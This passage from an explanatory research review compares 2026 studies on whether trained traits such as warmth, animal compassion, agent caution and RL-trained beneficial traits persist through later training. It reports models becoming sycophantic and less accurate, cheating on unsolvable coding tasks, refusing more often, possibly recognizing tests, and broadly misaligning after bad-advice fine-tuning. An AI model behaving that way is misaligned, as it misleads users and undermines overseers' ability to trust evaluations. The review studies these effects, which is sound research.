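Reluctance to contradict the user does not fully explain the errors on plain questions. When a user asks a trivia question without suggesting an answer, the model has nothing to contradict, yet the warm models were still about 7 points worse on such questions. That is well over half of the 11-point gap on questions where the user states a false belief. Some of the rewritten training replies may have lost a qualification or correction along with their formal tone, and a check of 50 messages could miss this. The cold replies would not necessarily have had the same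 fault. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of replies may differ in more than warmth.

The models became more accommodating as their wording became warmer, to users' detriment. This counts against the simplest surface-style reading, in which wording can change while everything else stays the same. The result isn't evidence of a cooperative disposition either, because the warm models were less accurate with sad users, and someone who cared about a sad person with a medical question would take extra care to get the answer right.

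Training can make a model more courteous without making it more likely to give in. Hua and colleagues' camping negotiator became more courteous while making fewer excessive concessions, because its reward also favored holding firm. The warmth training did not reward accuracy, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding both, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's responses.

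The experiment also doesn't show what a task reward would do to warmth. Supervised fine-tuning trained the wording directly, whereas a correctness reward doesn't depend on wording. If warmth lowers accuracy, training on a correctness reward could make a model colder. But the earlier KL calculation for courteous answers implies that, with an accuracy gap of about 7 points, this training would remove very little warmth.

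### Compassion after training on helpfulness or code

Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, studied whether a trait lasts through further training. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had been mid-trained on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals. Mid-training is a stage of further text prediction between pretraining and assistant training. They then trained copies of this model on general helpfulness or on coding, using either supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 examples or GRPO on 1,500 prompts.

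A language model judged each copy's answers to 30 English questions that touch on animal welfare. The criteria included acknowledging that animals can feel and trying to minimize harm.

| Training after the compassion documents | Compassion score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on coding | 65.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on helpfulness | 35.7% |
| GRPO on coding | 30.3% |
| GRPO on helpfulness | 15.4% |

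Helpfulness training eroded compassion more than coding training did, under both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning on coding did not significantly change the compassion score, but both GRPO runs lowered it significantly, even with a KL penalty of 0.1. Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training uses some of the same internal representations as compassion and interferes with it, while coding mostly uses others. They did not examine the models' representations to test this.

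Another result suggests that helpfulness data does not inherently reduce compassion. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a Llama 3.1 8B with no compassion training scored 10.2% on the same benchmark. Fine-tuning it on 5,000 examples from a general instruction dataset raised the score to 17.2% with one dataset and 20.4% with another. General assistant data may therefore move a model towards the moderate level of concern for animals reflected in that data, whether the model starts above or below it. This is only a possibility, because Seawell and colleagues used different datasets.

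The compassion score also depends heavily on what an answer mentions. In one question, a rancher was considering culling wild horses. The model with supervised fine-tuning on helpfulness recommended culling and fencing, gave a budget, and scored 0%. The coding-trained model also recommended culling, but it mentioned ethical considerations, fertility control and rehoming, and scored 100%. A model that had merely learned to write brief, practical answers would lose points on this question, which tests the advice a model gives rather than the actions it takes.

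Some of the decline may reflect poorer answers in general. After supervised fine-tuning on helpfulness, the model's score on control questions fell from 56% to 22%, while the coding version scored 78%. The helpfulness dataset, Dolly, has known quality problems. On a separate test of moral reasoning in three languages, both GRPO models scored below 30%, while the fine-tuned models scored just over 50%.

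Seawell and colleagues also report that coding scored 25.5 points higher than helpfulness on the English part of that test. But in a second run on the same 67 English questions, the gap was 2.8 points and not statistically significant. The claim about animal compassion is better supported than the claim about moral reasoning in general.

Both runs took their scores from reward models trained on preferences, although GRPO is often used with checkable answers. Even the coding run did not score programs by running them, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether compassion would survive a correctness reward. The two runs also used different reward models, so either the subject matter or the scoring could explain the gap between 30.3% and 15.4%.

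### Caution in agents that use tools

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found that a different trait, safety, survived much better. The agents worked on 144 tasks with simulated tools and received separate scores from 0 to 3 for the safety and helpfulness of their actions. Most requests were legitimate but risky. For example, one was to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but didn't specify by how much.

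Four small open models, all with earlier safety training from their developers, did badly on safety at first. They tended to act at once, and one simply guessed the new dose. Plaut therefore trained them with DPO to prefer safe behaviour, then trained them again with DPO to prefer helpful behaviour. For comparison, other copies had only one kind of training. The measure of survival was

$$\text{persistence} \;=\; \frac{\text{safety}(\text{safety, then helpfulness})-\text{safety}(\text{helpfulness only})}{\text{safety}(\text{safety only})-\text{safety}(\text{helpfulness only})}$$

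A value of 1 means that helpfulness training did no damage to safety, and 0 means that it completely undid the safety training. The average was 0.84 whether β was 0.05 or 0.1, and individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. When safety training came second, it removed nearly all of the earlier gains in helpfulness, with average persistence of 0.11 and 0.04.

Plaut points out that the KL-like anchor in DPO can't explain this difference, because both stages had one. The way Plaut selected the training pairs may explain some of it. DPO learned only from pairs of attempts whose scores differed by at least 2 points. An agent that notices missing information and offers the user clear options typically scores 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, while one that proceeds unsafely scores 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. The safety data could therefore include many pairs that favoured asking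 over acting, but the helpfulness data would usually exclude the reverse pairs because their scores differed by only 1 point. Caution may have survived helpfulness training largely because that training rarely penalized it.

Plaut also acknowledges that the helpfulness training may simply have been ineffective. Across all the training combinations, greater safety went with less helpfulness, although the data included examples of agents that were both safe and helpful.

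The trait that survived was at least partly a grounding act. After safety training, the model that had guessed the metformin dose asked the user to confirm the new amount instead of changing the dose. Single-turn preference data tends to discourage such questions, but here the judges scored the agent's whole attempt, and acting on a guess could lower its safety score.

The two survival studies are compatible if later training erodes a trait only when that training favours a different behaviour. By imitating Dolly's answers, Seawell and colleagues' model learned a complete alternative way to answer questions about animals. Plaut's helpfulness data seldom included a comparison between a careful question and a reckless action. This would also explain why Hua and colleagues' buyers became less polite when trained to imitate curt negotiators, but not when trained on a reward that ignored wording.

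### Rewarding beneficial traits

The studies discussed so far trained a trait by imitation, text prediction or preferences. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning instead. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and care about risks. A language model generated difficult conversations in 12 areas of life, such as medicine, law and business, each with criteria for a good response.

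These conversations made up 5% of the trained model's reinforcement-learning data, and OpenAI's standard mixture made up the other 95%. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing power, but trained only on the standard mixture.

The trait-trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations built by other researchers or teams, with a mean improvement of 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30, and the model did significantly worse on three. The evaluations covered honesty, cheating on tasks, safety, health and more.

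One example shows the difference between a warm manner and concern for someone's welfare. A user who was stopping a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, asked only for calm films to watch. The baseline model suggested several and added "Treat yourself gently", but did not mention that stopping suddenly can cause seizures. The trait-trained model gave that warning, urged the user to speak to a doctor or pharmacist, and then suggested films.

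To see how far the effect spread, Jagadeesh and colleagues limited the 5% to health conversations and tested the model on other subjects. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, by a mean of 11.3 points. On coding tasks with no honest solution, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. When they instead left out all health and science conversations, the model still improved on health questions.

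The reward mattered more than the conversations. Training with the trait reward significantly improved seven of ten representative evaluations, while training on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness significantly improved none. Standard training and a helpfulness reward evidently do not produce these traits by themselves.

A model could also score well on such tests by refusing more often. The trait-trained model's refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues considered only questions that both models answered, the trait-trained model was still better on 19 of 20 evaluations. The model may also have learned to recognize tests. But it improved on 14 of 16 evaluations drawn from real use, though by an average of only 3.6 points.

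### Resistance to pressure

Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to push the models into bad behaviour. When a prompt told them to play a careless medical adviser, the baseline's average score on health evaluations fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.46 to 0.34. Both responded about equally to a prompt that encouraged careful advice, so the trait-trained model had not simply become harder to instruct.

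They also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far scores fell.

| Evaluation | Model without reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model learned much of the bad medical advice, but its behaviour elsewhere deteriorated far less than the comparison model's. However, the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so Jagadeesh and colleagues can't tell whether the traits protected the model or whether any long run of reinforcement learning would have done the same. The prompting test is better evidence for the traits' effect, because its comparison model had received the same amount of training.

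This is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can create something like a disposition, since the improvements appeared in subjects and tasks that the trait training did not cover. But that training rewarded the traits themselves. A reward for a good price or a right answer does not, so the result gives no reason to expect task reward to produce a disposition as a by-product.

### Which results concern conduct

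Only the warmth study set out to change wording. The others trained values or behaviour, and none counted courteous phrases.

| Study | What the training targeted | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Warm wording | Accuracy and agreement with false beliefs |
| Seawell and colleagues | Compassion for animals | Considerations that the model mentions in its advice |
| Plaut | Safe use of tools | Actions in a simulated environment |
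| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Honesty, fairness and similar traits | Mostly written answers, with some coding and tool use |

Plaut's results are the clearest evidence about conduct, because the agent could change a medical record or delete a file, though only in simulation. Cheating on a coding task is also conduct. Seawell and colleagues' results are closer to wording, since a model can mention the suffering of horses without being inclined to prevent it.

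### Character training that stays narrow

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training at Anthropic "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape the character of its Claude models often change their behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement from people who study the models closely, not a measured rate, so it can't be compared directly with 44 evaluations out of 53. But it covers a wider range of attempts than one successful experiment, and researchers are more likely to publish an intervention that worked than one that didn't.

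The kind of training seems to matter. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports that demonstrations of good behaviour are often not enough. Training generalized better when Claude learned to explain why some actions are better than others, or learned from richer descriptions of its character. Even fictional stories about admirable AIs improved its behaviour on tests that looked nothing like the stories. Jagadeesh and colleagues' conversations covered many situations with competing pressures, though they did not teach reasons in this way. The reward depended on handling those pressures well, which would be hard to do with a few stock phrases.

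Courtesy training usually has neither feature. Polite customer-service replies contain many apologies and thanks, but few cases where being considerate requires a sacrifice. By Anthropic's account, a model trained to imitate them may be polite in customer service but learn little about how to treat people elsewhere.
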